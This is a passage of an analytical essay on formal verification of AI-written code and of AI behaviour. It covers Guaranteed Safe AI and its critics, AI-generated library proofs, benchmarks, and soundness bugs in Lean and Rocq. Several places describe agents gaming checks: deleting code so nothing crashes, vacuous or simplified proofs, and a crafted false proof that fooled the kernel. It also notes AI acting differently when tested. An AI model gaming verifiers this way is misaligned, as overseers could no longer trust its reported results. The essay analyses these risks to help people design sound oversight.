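Premise 3, that the model fits the world, is harder to defend when software controls physical things. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, try to extend the argument to such software. In their proposal, a world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI or its outputs against both. The world model has the same role as the environment model M, but it must predict outcomes in the world as well as the conditions in which a program runs.

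Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank that must stay below 100 degrees. According to the world model, one minute of heating adds 4 to 6 degrees, and the tank warms by at most 3 more after the heater goes off. At 90 degrees, the AI proposes another minute of heating. The tank could then reach 96, and 99 after the heater goes off, so the verifier allows it. At 92 degrees, the same proposal could take the tank to 101. The verifier rejects it, regardless of whether the AI understands the danger or intends to cause it, and a simple backup controller switches the heater off.

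The guarantee can be a yes-or-no proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Their scale for specifications starts with no specification and ends at level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. They admit that even a rule such as "never give harmful advice" is very hard to formalise, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world.

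They have several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Such guarantees are therefore much more useful over short periods, after which the verifier can check again.

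Another answer is that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must predict the world well, so people should be able to build accurate world models too. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the world model has to be accurate for every action the verifier would allow.

Most of these proposals concern what an AI produces, so the AI itself can remain a black box. The alternative is to prove things about the neural network directly. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, by a supporter of formal methods, calls that approach a "nonstarter". In one attempt on toy networks, the work needed for a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width required nearly eight times as much work.

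ARIA, a British research funding agency, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that set out to build such a system. Its original plan, from early 2024, also had the political aim of building consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". The programme has since dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that frontier models were improving so quickly that general-purpose AI would probably soon have the necessary skills.

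Dalrymple is now the programme's technical advisor, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names Nora Ammann as the new director. The programme's updated thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), redirects the £18 million set aside for training AI models to tools for modelling and proof. It says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

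The change of plan supports premise 4, since AI became useful for proofs sooner than the programme expected. But it also moves the first applications towards software, where premise 3 is easiest to satisfy. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier. The thesis also leaves open how much the programme can gain from AI agents, because this depends on how aligned and reliable they are. This is a difficulty for the claim that a passed check makes the author irrelevant. The claim may hold for a proof, but the programme also aims to use AI to help people write the models and specifications.

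### A check is one layer, and people keep judging the result

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally show that the requirement gap and the model gap are closed. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap.
2. The recorded requirements R leave things out, because people discover some of what they want only when they see what the software does.
3. No reasoning inside the environment model M can show that M includes everything important, and the world keeps changing.
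4. AI agents search quickly for whatever passes, and often lack the background knowledge that leads a human engineer to reject a silly solution.
5. Therefore, a pass is only part of the evidence for releasing a program P. People must keep judging how P behaves in use, and change R, M or the evaluator E when they reject what they see.

Refunds illustrate premise 2. An agent handles thousands of refunds below a hundred dollars without trouble. Then it pays out its first refund of several thousand dollars, and the company realises that it wants a person to approve payments of that size. It had no such rule because the question had never come up.

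Krentsel and colleagues object to training an AI to predict what people would say in new cases, because many predictors would agree with every past judgement and still disagree with each other about the next case. Adding more AI reviewers has a similar problem if they all work from the same requirements and the same model. They can examine the program more closely, but they have no new evidence about what the company wants or how the world behaves.

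They therefore add what they call an assurance–revision loop around the usual cycle of writing and checking. "Assurance" here means justified confidence that the program will do what people want in the real world. When evidence casts doubt on the program, before or after release, the team goes through five steps:

1. Preserve the evidence needed to reproduce the behaviour.
2. Work out whether the fault lies in P, R, M, E or an operational safeguard.
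3. Revise whatever was at fault.
4. Run the cycle of writing and checking again.
5. Release the new version gradually, with limits on who it affects, clear conditions for stopping and a tested way to recover.

For the key-value store, step 3 means correcting the requirements and the benchmark. The team can also add a monitor that compares the values clients read with the values they wrote.

Even before anything goes wrong, the team treats agent-written software as possibly compromised and gives it only the access it needs. A new version might run first on recorded traffic, then on a copy of live traffic, where it affects no one, and then for a small group of users. If the agent has a question that only a person can settle and nobody is available, it should take only actions that someone can undo.

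Krentsel and colleagues expect two bottlenecks as code becomes easy to produce, and both would remain even if proofs took no effort. One is human judgement, because only people with the authority to do so can decide which behaviour is acceptable. The other is faithful evaluation, meaning tests in conditions close enough to real use. Such tests are often slow and expensive, and more computing power does not make a rare event happen sooner.

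De Moura also expects people to spend more time on specifications, but mostly before the code exists. Krentsel and colleagues think people will discover some of the most important requirements only afterwards. They base this on past failures and established engineering practice. They call for benchmarks with hidden omissions and changing conditions to measure how well different ways of working uncover such problems.

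They also allow for exceptions. In formal mathematics, the formal system is itself the subject, so the model gap can effectively disappear, though someone can still formalize a conjecture incorrectly. Speeding up an existing program is also easier than writing one from scratch, because the old program shows how the new one should behave. But if no test stores a 4-megabyte value, testing the two versions against each other won't show whether they handle values of that size the same way.

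The verification firm Runtime Verification takes a similar position. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had asked an AI model to formalise a piece of Anthropic's software in Lean, and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real and call the method an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not show that the rest of the code is correct.

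Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone has to decide what "correct" means, including whether items should always leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations happen in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If they choose the wrong property, a valid proof of it doesn't show that the queue works as intended.

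The AI may also leave out an error path when it translates the program into Lean, and the proof would then be about a different program. Tolmach and Klaus recommend mechanical translation based on precise rules for the original language. Fixing a wrong rule corrects every translation that uses it. The firm sells this kind of work, so it has a commercial reason to say that customers still need experts. The queue example is still convincing, because an engineer can see that each question has more than one reasonable answer.

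### Formal checks mostly move the trust

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs of program correctness would never earn the confidence that mathematicians have in proofs of theorems. Mathematicians do not believe a theorem just because somebody has written a proof, they argued. Other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and mistakes tend to surface along the way. Hardly anyone would do this for proofs that programs are correct, because they are long and dull.

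Small kernels address part of this objection because they can check proofs that no person will ever read, but the objection still applies to specifications. Hundreds of people contribute to Lean's mathematical library, so there is a fair chance that someone will run into trouble with a bad definition and report it. But a specification that an agent wrote for one company's billing system may have at most one reader.

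Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) argues, in Krentsel and colleagues' summary, that correctness within a model cannot establish that the model represents the real world. Smith gives the example of an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large missile attack in 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. The program might have met its specification perfectly, but proving this would not have helped, because nobody had thought to include the moon.

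Formal code can be written as carelessly as any other code. A slightly wrong definition can make a theorem trivially true. For example, a theorem about what a program does when it finishes is trivially true if the program never finishes. An AI may also find the original program too complicated, write a simpler one, and prove that one correct, even though the bugs were in the complicated parts it left out.

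It is also unclear how much a specification should cover. A proof about a nuclear reactor's control program could take for granted the compiler, the chip, or the way the reactor heats up. Including these makes the proof more informative but the specification longer, so a specification short enough for a busy person to review may assume a lot.

Put together, the sceptical argument is:

1. A proof connects one formal text to another, and cannot reach the world or anyone's intentions.
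2. What the proof means therefore depends on whoever wrote the definitions, the model and the specification, and few people can read these well.
3. The harms that people fear most from AI involve bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model accurately.
4. A valid proof makes people more confident, including about things it does not cover.
5. Therefore, a pass mostly moves the trust from the author of the code to the authors of the model and the specification, and people may be worse off if they relax because of it.

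Premise 4 has the least direct support. Krentsel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too heavily on automation, but that research was not about proofs.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) develops premise 3 in reply to Guaranteed Safe AI and related proposals. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to look for bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool did not check any part of the physical landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

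Dickson sets out five limitations:

- Proofs are about symbols. For a physical system, they can at best cover a rough approximation of its behaviour over a short time.
- The most worrying threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, Dickson argues, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.
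- A simulation also needs accurate starting data. A project at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
- AI will help with proofs, but may not help enough with models until it is already dangerous. Decades of work by human experts have not solved these modelling problems, so Dickson doubts that adding many AI systems of similar ability would do so quickly.
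- Nobody can easily tell whether a proof belongs to the machine in front of them. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to confirm that the system at the other end is the one in the proof.

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* who supports proof-carrying code argues that it is much easier to specify that a program is safe from others than that others are safe from the program. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But to prove that it never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, one would need a specification that describes every bug in every system the program might contact.

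In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on the testing tool Hypothesis, also emphasises the gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. Hatfield-Dodds says each gap is a substantial difficulty.

Dickson still recommends formal verification for finding flaws in the software that runs power plants and water treatment, and expects it to help make self-driving cars safer. But Dickson concludes that people should look elsewhere for protection against the most serious threats from AI.

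### How they answer one another

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that Dickson asks too much of a model, because a model can be accurate without being exact. The tank's world model predicts that one minute of heating will raise the temperature by between 4 and 6 degrees. If the true increase always falls in that range, the guarantee holds.

Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. One could show that a virus cannot infect people, without simulating a body, by checking each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, but it would not miss a virus that can get in.

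This is a good answer to the claim that only a whole-body simulation would do, but it does not cover all of Dickson's concerns, because Dickson also mentions that someone could insert harmful DNA directly into a cell. The test would correctly show that the sequence cannot enter a cell by itself, and the harm would happen anyway. Ammann calls the plan too hard for current capabilities, and a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

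The same commenter asks why anyone with a guarantee would also need to monitor the system, as Ammann recommends. One reason is that the guarantee depends on the model, which may be wrong. Suppose a new chemical in the tank heats up by 8 degrees a minute, which is outside the model's range. If heating starts at 70 degrees, the monitor detects that the tank has reached 78 instead of at most 76, and the backup controller takes over in time. If it starts at 90, the tank is already at 98 when the monitor detects the problem, and could still reach 101. A monitor therefore can't always make up for a bad model.

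Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, and do not have to verify existing ones. This is a strong point about software and computer hardware, which people design, but it does not help with human bodies. Omohundro also cites a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to claim that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every situation that fits the axioms. If the axioms leave out a relevant fact about the system, a true safety property may have no proof, and Omohundro and Dickson already disagree about whether people can write good enough axioms.

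Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to the particular system it belongs to. These work only if nobody has tampered with the hardware, so someone has to check that too. Ammann also agrees that some problems are a poor fit, and says Guaranteed Safe AI is not a promising way to build a safe chatbot but suits areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

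Supporters of proof also answer Krentsel and colleagues that evidence from tests and real use covers only what has happened so far. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A proof covers cases that nobody has tried, and it may be the only way to find a rare failure in time.

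The sceptics' examples also pose a problem for the assurance–revision loop. The loop uses failures to revise the requirements, so it works best when failures are small. In a discussion below the essay, Dickson dismisses a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will produce a bioweapon only 1% of the time, because a single failure is too serious. Revising the requirements after such a failure would help little. Krentsel and colleagues want strict limits on access and human approval for irreversible actions, which reduces this risk, but the person approving an action still has to recognise the danger.

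Krentsel and colleagues reply to de Moura that formal methods "shift the gaps but do not close them". They point out that developers often formalise only part of a requirement to keep the proof manageable, and that a proof about a misstated requirement "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". But unlike Dickson, they think agent-written proofs are worth having wherever the risk justifies producing them. A proof removes one source of error and leaves people free to look for others.

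The three positions are therefore closer on principle than their slogans suggest. They lead to different decisions because their holders expect different answers to six factual questions:

1. How much of an agent's work can a verifier check? De Moura expects proofs to spread through the whole foundation of modern software. Dickson expects them to remain mostly about code.
2. Can the verifier be wrong, or can an agent fool it? If this happens often, even a perfect specification is not enough to make the author irrelevant.
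3. How much do specifications leave unsaid? Miranda's argument needs statements that a person can read and judge. Tolmach and Klaus think that most of the difficulty is in writing them.
4. Does the checked model match the running system? Ammann relies on cautious models that include the truth somewhere in their range, while Smith's example is of a model that left out the moon.
5. What changes when an agent searches for anything that passes? De Moura expects a proof to withstand that pressure. Krentsel and colleagues expect the search to find whatever the requirements and the model omit.
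6. Can people make incomplete specifications good enough? If they can do it before release, most of the value of a proof survives. If they can do it only after something has gone wrong, a pass is worth much less where the first failure is a disaster.

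## How much of an agent's work can be checked

De Moura predicts that proofs will spread through ordinary software, and the best evidence for this came in October 2026. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The project used the libraries' existing tests as specifications, so nobody had to write new ones.

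### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. Each library has a harness, a short program that takes some bytes and passes them to the library. For a library that reads image files, the harness might open the bytes as an image and then close it.

A fuzzer can try only some of the possible inputs. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project, called OSS-Verify, covers the rest:

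1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For code in C or C++, it adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access instead of silently corrupting data.
2. A tool combines the machine code with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process. From these it generates a theorem, which is roughly that the program never crashes. No person writes any part of the theorem.
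3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. For each one, the program has to finish normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that programmers write into the code, which stops the program if it is false).

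An agent could make its job easier by deleting code, because a library that does nothing never crashes. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing.

### What the project proved

Claude proved these theorems for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs while doing so. Some of the bugs only occur with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to produce. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

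*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs total 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

Before AI models could write proofs, formal verification was slow. The operating system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. It has 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the need for years of expert effort no longer rules out proofs for most real projects.

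The claim about cost seems right, but the two efforts proved different things. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. The other effort proved that a library never crashes, which doesn't rule out wrong answers.

Some of the harnesses do check answers. For example, a harness might be written to crash if compressing and then decompressing data changes it, so its theorem gives the same kind of guarantee as the earlier Lean theorem about zlib. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its compression format.

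The theorems apply to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and to RISC-V processors, which few laptops or servers use. Both restrictions already look temporary. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program for the much more common x86 processors, and believes it is the first of its kind. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project with 1.6 million lines of Rocq, in which many Claude agents work in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, using a method designed for code that does several things at once.

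### A proof about one way of using a library

The limitations of the harnesses are harder to overcome. A fuzz harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to a library, and the theorem covers only that series.

Lim and colleagues constructed an example to show what this can miss. A library has functions to open a piece of data, read from it and close it. The harness opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it. The read function should never copy more bytes than are left, but a bug makes it limit each read to the total size of the data. The two limits are the same for the harness because it reads only once, from the start, so Claude could prove that the harness never crashes.

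Another program might have 64 bytes of data, read 40 of them, and then ask for 40 more. Reading in chunks like this is normal. Only 24 bytes are left, but the function copies 40, so the last 16 come from whatever is next in memory, which could be a password. The example does not show how many of the 123 libraries have such bugs, but the proofs would not rule them out.

Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which uses the input bytes to decide which functions to call and in what order. A proof that covers every input then covers every order. The harness must exclude orders that the library forbids, such as reading before opening, because a crash there would be the caller's fault. AI agents worked out which orders are forbidden from the code and documentation of 29 libraries, and the researchers checked the harnesses by hand. The researchers released the harnesses as a challenge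 to others, since a proof about arbitrarily long series of calls is harder to write.

*Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an early test of a related idea. A coding agent built verification tasks from two real C projects, curl and libuv, and existing verifiers then found past assertion failures in them. This is encouraging, but finding old bugs is easier than proving that no new ones remain.

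### Network configurations

Researchers were already using network verifiers to check language models' output in early 2023. Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate a router configuration from Cisco's language into Juniper's. Batfish checked the syntax, and a tool called Campion looked for differences in behaviour between the original and the translation. A script turned each error, such as a link with a cost of 1 in the original but 0 in the translation, into a plain-English prompt. The researchers pasted the prompts into ChatGPT by hand because they had no way to connect it to the verifiers.

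In one run, GPT-4 needed 20 automatic prompts and 2 from a person, a ratio of ten to one. In another task, GPT-4 configured six routers so that internet providers connected to the network could not reach each other through it, and the ratio was six to one.

These ratios count every automatic prompt as one that a person would otherwise have written, and they don't measure how much thought each human prompt took. GPT-4 also failed to fix some errors when given only the automatic prompts. The Cisco file contained the condition "ge 24", which matches address blocks with a prefix of 24 bits or more. GPT-4 usually left it out, and when told about the difference, it sometimes invented syntax that Juniper routers do not accept.

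GPT-4 also did better when the feedback was about a specific router and rule. When the researchers instead gave it an example of a packet that the whole network handled wrongly, it switched back and forth between wrong strategies.

*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could turn 13 plain-English requests from network operators into configurations, with three attempts at each. The verifier checked only syntax. A third of the configurations passed at first, and GPT-4o used the error messages to repair 87.5% of the rest within five rounds. Experts then judged whether the final configurations did what the operators wanted.

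| What GPT-4o had to work with | Correct configurations |
|---|---|
| Syntax verifier only | 0% |
| Network state described in words, no verifier | 33% |
| Network state as raw configuration files, with the verifier | 46% |
| Network state described in words, with the verifier | 77% |

Without information about the network, GPT-4o made up details on every request. The verifier could not catch a made-up address if its syntax was correct. The system did much better once it looked up the current state of the network, especially when GPT-4o first described that state in words. The remaining mistakes included inconsistent addresses, devices left unconfigured, and missing "deny" rules. A tool such as Batfish could catch a missing "deny" rule, but only if someone had specified which traffic to block.

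Qi, Yu and Huang (2025), in *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis*, used a verifier that looks at behaviour. It sets up a test network, applies the configuration, and checks whether the routers connect to their neighbours and whether selected machines can reach each other. The agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had up to 20 attempts at each of 628 cases:

- With only the verifier's reports to guide it, the agent passed 54% of cases.
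- With structured instructions as well, it passed 72%.
- When the system also supplied a working configuration from a similar network, it passed 88%.

A pass here means that the configuration worked in one test run. Batfish, by contrast, covers every packet in a query.

All of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes and need fewer rounds. But a syntax checker still can't determine whether an address is the right one, however good the model is.

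### Types

A type checker can also guide a model while it writes. Language models produce code in small pieces called tokens, and the checker can block any token that would make it impossible for the finished program to pass the type check. In the `shipping` function from earlier, this would stop a model from writing code that returns the text `"free"` where the function must return a number.

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler and colleagues (2025) built such a system for TypeScript. On short programming tasks, it cut compile errors by more than half. But the number of new programs that worked correctly rose by only a few per cent, which makes sense because a `shipping` function with the wrong rates still passes the type check. The gain was larger when models repaired programs that did not compile.

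### Proving that a program is correct

Several benchmarks supply specifications of what a function should do, and measure how often AI models can prove that their code meets them.

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues used two such benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. Each task is to write a single function in Lean. If the model's function passed the tests, the model had 50 attempts to prove that the function met the specification, and then 50 to prove that it did not.

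| Result | Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, but no proof either way | 113 | 59 | 101 | 43 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Failed the type check | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |
| Total | 189 | 153 | 189 | 153 |

Opus 4.6 wrote 142 functions that passed Verina's tests and proved 29 of them correct. On VeriBench, it proved 1 out of 60. Neither model proved any function wrong.

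Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved functions are probably correct, and every one they inspected was correct. So the table shows how often the models could supply a proof, not how often their code was wrong.

Newer models with more time would probably prove many more short functions correct. Each attempt had a limit of 4,096 tokens, a few pages of text. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. It would be surprising if a model with even a small fraction of that budget still could not prove short functions correct.

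### Bugs that the tests missed

Benchmark functions are small and self-contained, so Amrollahi and colleagues also looked at SWE-Bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. They chose six bugs that the projects' own tests had missed and wrote a Lean specification for each. In all six cases, only the corrected code satisfied the specification.

One of the bugs was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A derangement is a rearrangement of a list that leaves no item in its original place. SymPy's function was supposed to produce only derangements, but it compared each candidate with the sorted version of the list instead of the list itself. This makes no difference if the list is already sorted. But when the list was 1, 0, the old code compared the candidate 1, 0 with 0, 1, found a difference in both places, and accepted it, even though neither item had moved.

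Another SymPy function sorted equations into types so that the right solver could handle them. It classified x⁴ + y² = c as a sum of fourth powers because it checked the highest power but not whether the other powers matched it.

Tests easily miss bugs that few inputs trigger. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it still has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A proof covers every input, but only for the property it proves.

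However, the researchers wrote these specifications after reading the bug reports. Anyone who knew about the derangement bug could also have caught it with one extra test on the list 1, 0. A specification written in advance would be more impressive, because its author would have to think of the right property without knowing where the bug was. The derangement specification is also deliberately incomplete, so a function that rejected every candidate would satisfy it.

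The six cases came from about twenty attempts. Some of the others captured the bug but relied on assumptions that did not fit the rest of the project. The specifications were short, with a median of 28 lines, and applied to Lean versions of small pieces of Python. Amrollahi and colleagues say the main unsolved problem is code that spans many files, keeps state from earlier steps, or does several things at once. Most of the software that companies ask agents to work on is like this. The xv6 project suggests that agents can help with such code too, but it also shows that even a small operating system needs a large amount of proof.

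### When the agent also writes the theorem

In the Verina tasks, the model received a finished specification. An agent working on ordinary software usually gets a request in English and some existing code, and would have to write the specification itself.

A larger release of Stanford's *VeriBench* benchmark contains 884 Python programs. The agent has to translate each program into Lean, then state and prove theorems about it. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code produced files that compiled every time, but their theorems covered only about 10% of what the human-written reference theorems covered.

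In one of the tasks, a function copies data into a fixed amount of space, and the safe version rejects data that is too long. An agent could prove several true theorems about what the function returns without stating that the data has to fit. The file would compile even though it lacked the theorem that separates the safe version from the dangerous one.

Another AI model estimated the coverage, so the 10% is approximate. In a separate check, an AI judge's scores correlated only moderately with human scores (about 0.61). Newer models have also since replaced the ones the agents used. Still, the difference between 100% and 10% is far too big to attribute to the judge's errors.

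The word "verified" can hide the same problem. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems in Dafny, using instructions from an earlier study. In Dafny, a programmer states what a function's result must satisfy in a line that starts with `ensures`. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 problems, but about 95% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line.

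Dafny had checked some things, such as that the programs always finish, but it could not check that their answers were right, because the programs had no `ensures` line stating what the right answer was. Opus 4.7 was not cheating, because the example in its instructions had no `ensures` line either. But a reader who saw only "99.1% verified" would wrongly think Dafny had checked the answers.

Vempaty and colleagues then used their own system, which rejects any program whose `ensures` lines do not refer to a separate specification. AI agents wrote those specifications as well. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. On the harder set of 687 problems, only 535 of 6,870 attempts (about 8%) succeeded from start to finish. Proofs of correctness are therefore much harder to get from an agent than one would expect from the 99.1%, and people still have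 to check what the agent decided to prove.

### Work with no formal acceptance test

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people have started to ask what they still can't prove. In software, one answer is whether a program follows rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. Such bugs rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect.

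Suppose an online shop's program accepts the same one-time discount code twice. The program can still have correct types and a valid proof that it never crashes. A verifier could catch the bug if someone specified that each code works only once. Without that specification, a person or an AI model has to find the bug by guessing what the shop's owner wanted, rather than by applying fixed rules.

Some properties are easy to state but have to be measured rather than proved, such as how fast a website loads for customers in another country or how a live network performs under heavy traffic.

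Much of what agents do outside programming has no formal test for the part that matters most. Usually a verifier can check some of it:

| Agent's task | What a verifier can check | What has no formal test |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on a refund | The amount is within the limit, and the customer has not had the refund already | Whether the refund is fair |
| Summarise a contract | Every quotation appears in the contract | Whether the summary leaves out something important |
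| Book a trip | The dates are right and the price is within budget | Whether the traveller would rather pay a little more to avoid a 5 a.m. flight |
| Design a web page | The code is valid and the text meets a minimum contrast | Whether visitors understand the page |
| Plan a laboratory experiment | The units are consistent and the quantities add up | Whether the experiment answers the question |

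The checks that software can perform are worth automating. A payment system can enforce a refund limit no matter what the agent decides, which protects the company from the most expensive mistakes. Automated checks help much less when an agent summarizes a contract. The summary could quote every other clause accurately but omit the one that lets the other side cancel without notice, and the client would only find out if someone read the contract.

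## Whether the verifier itself can be wrong or fooled

Rocq's kernel checked Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, so those proofs are only as reliable as the kernel. De Moura's case for trusting Lean proofs likewise depends on Lean's kernel. In 2026, people used AI models to look for mistakes in kernels and found quite a few.

### The bugs of 2026

A soundness bug in a proof assistant lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Tristan Stérin found seven such bugs in Rocq with Claude's help. In July, Patrick Hulin found one in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of `False` or any other statement.

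In Lean, `False` is a statement that should have no proof. Everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can prove `False` can prove 2 + 2 = 5 in one more step. A single soundness bug therefore lets anyone who knows about it prove any statement. It does not invalidate existing proofs unless they rely on it.

Hulin's bug could be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that rechecks an agent's proof against a trusted statement, but the next bug did.

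A verifier flaw came to light through an AI-assisted Lean "proof" that the Collatz conjecture is false, which Ramana Kumar published on 25 July. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found a number that doesn't reach 1. The "proof" contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs.

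De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how both tools failed. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of a complicated data type. Nanoda made that check but skipped a different one, and Kumar's proof got past both tools because of these omissions. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. The fix for nanoda was already a week old. Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

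The proof fooled the software more than it fooled people. Max, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, describes the proof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company and says that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the cheat.

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and found more mistakes. The notes for Lean's August release list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five, including the Collatz one, could let a false proof pass comparator unless the user had also switched on an external checker.

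In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The very short "proof" relied on compiled code, which appeared in the list of axioms as usual, so anyone who followed Lean's advice on validating proofs would have noticed.

De Moura stresses that the Collatz bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. But someone relying on Lean's verdict needs both the logic and the program to be correct.

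### Whether agents exploit these bugs

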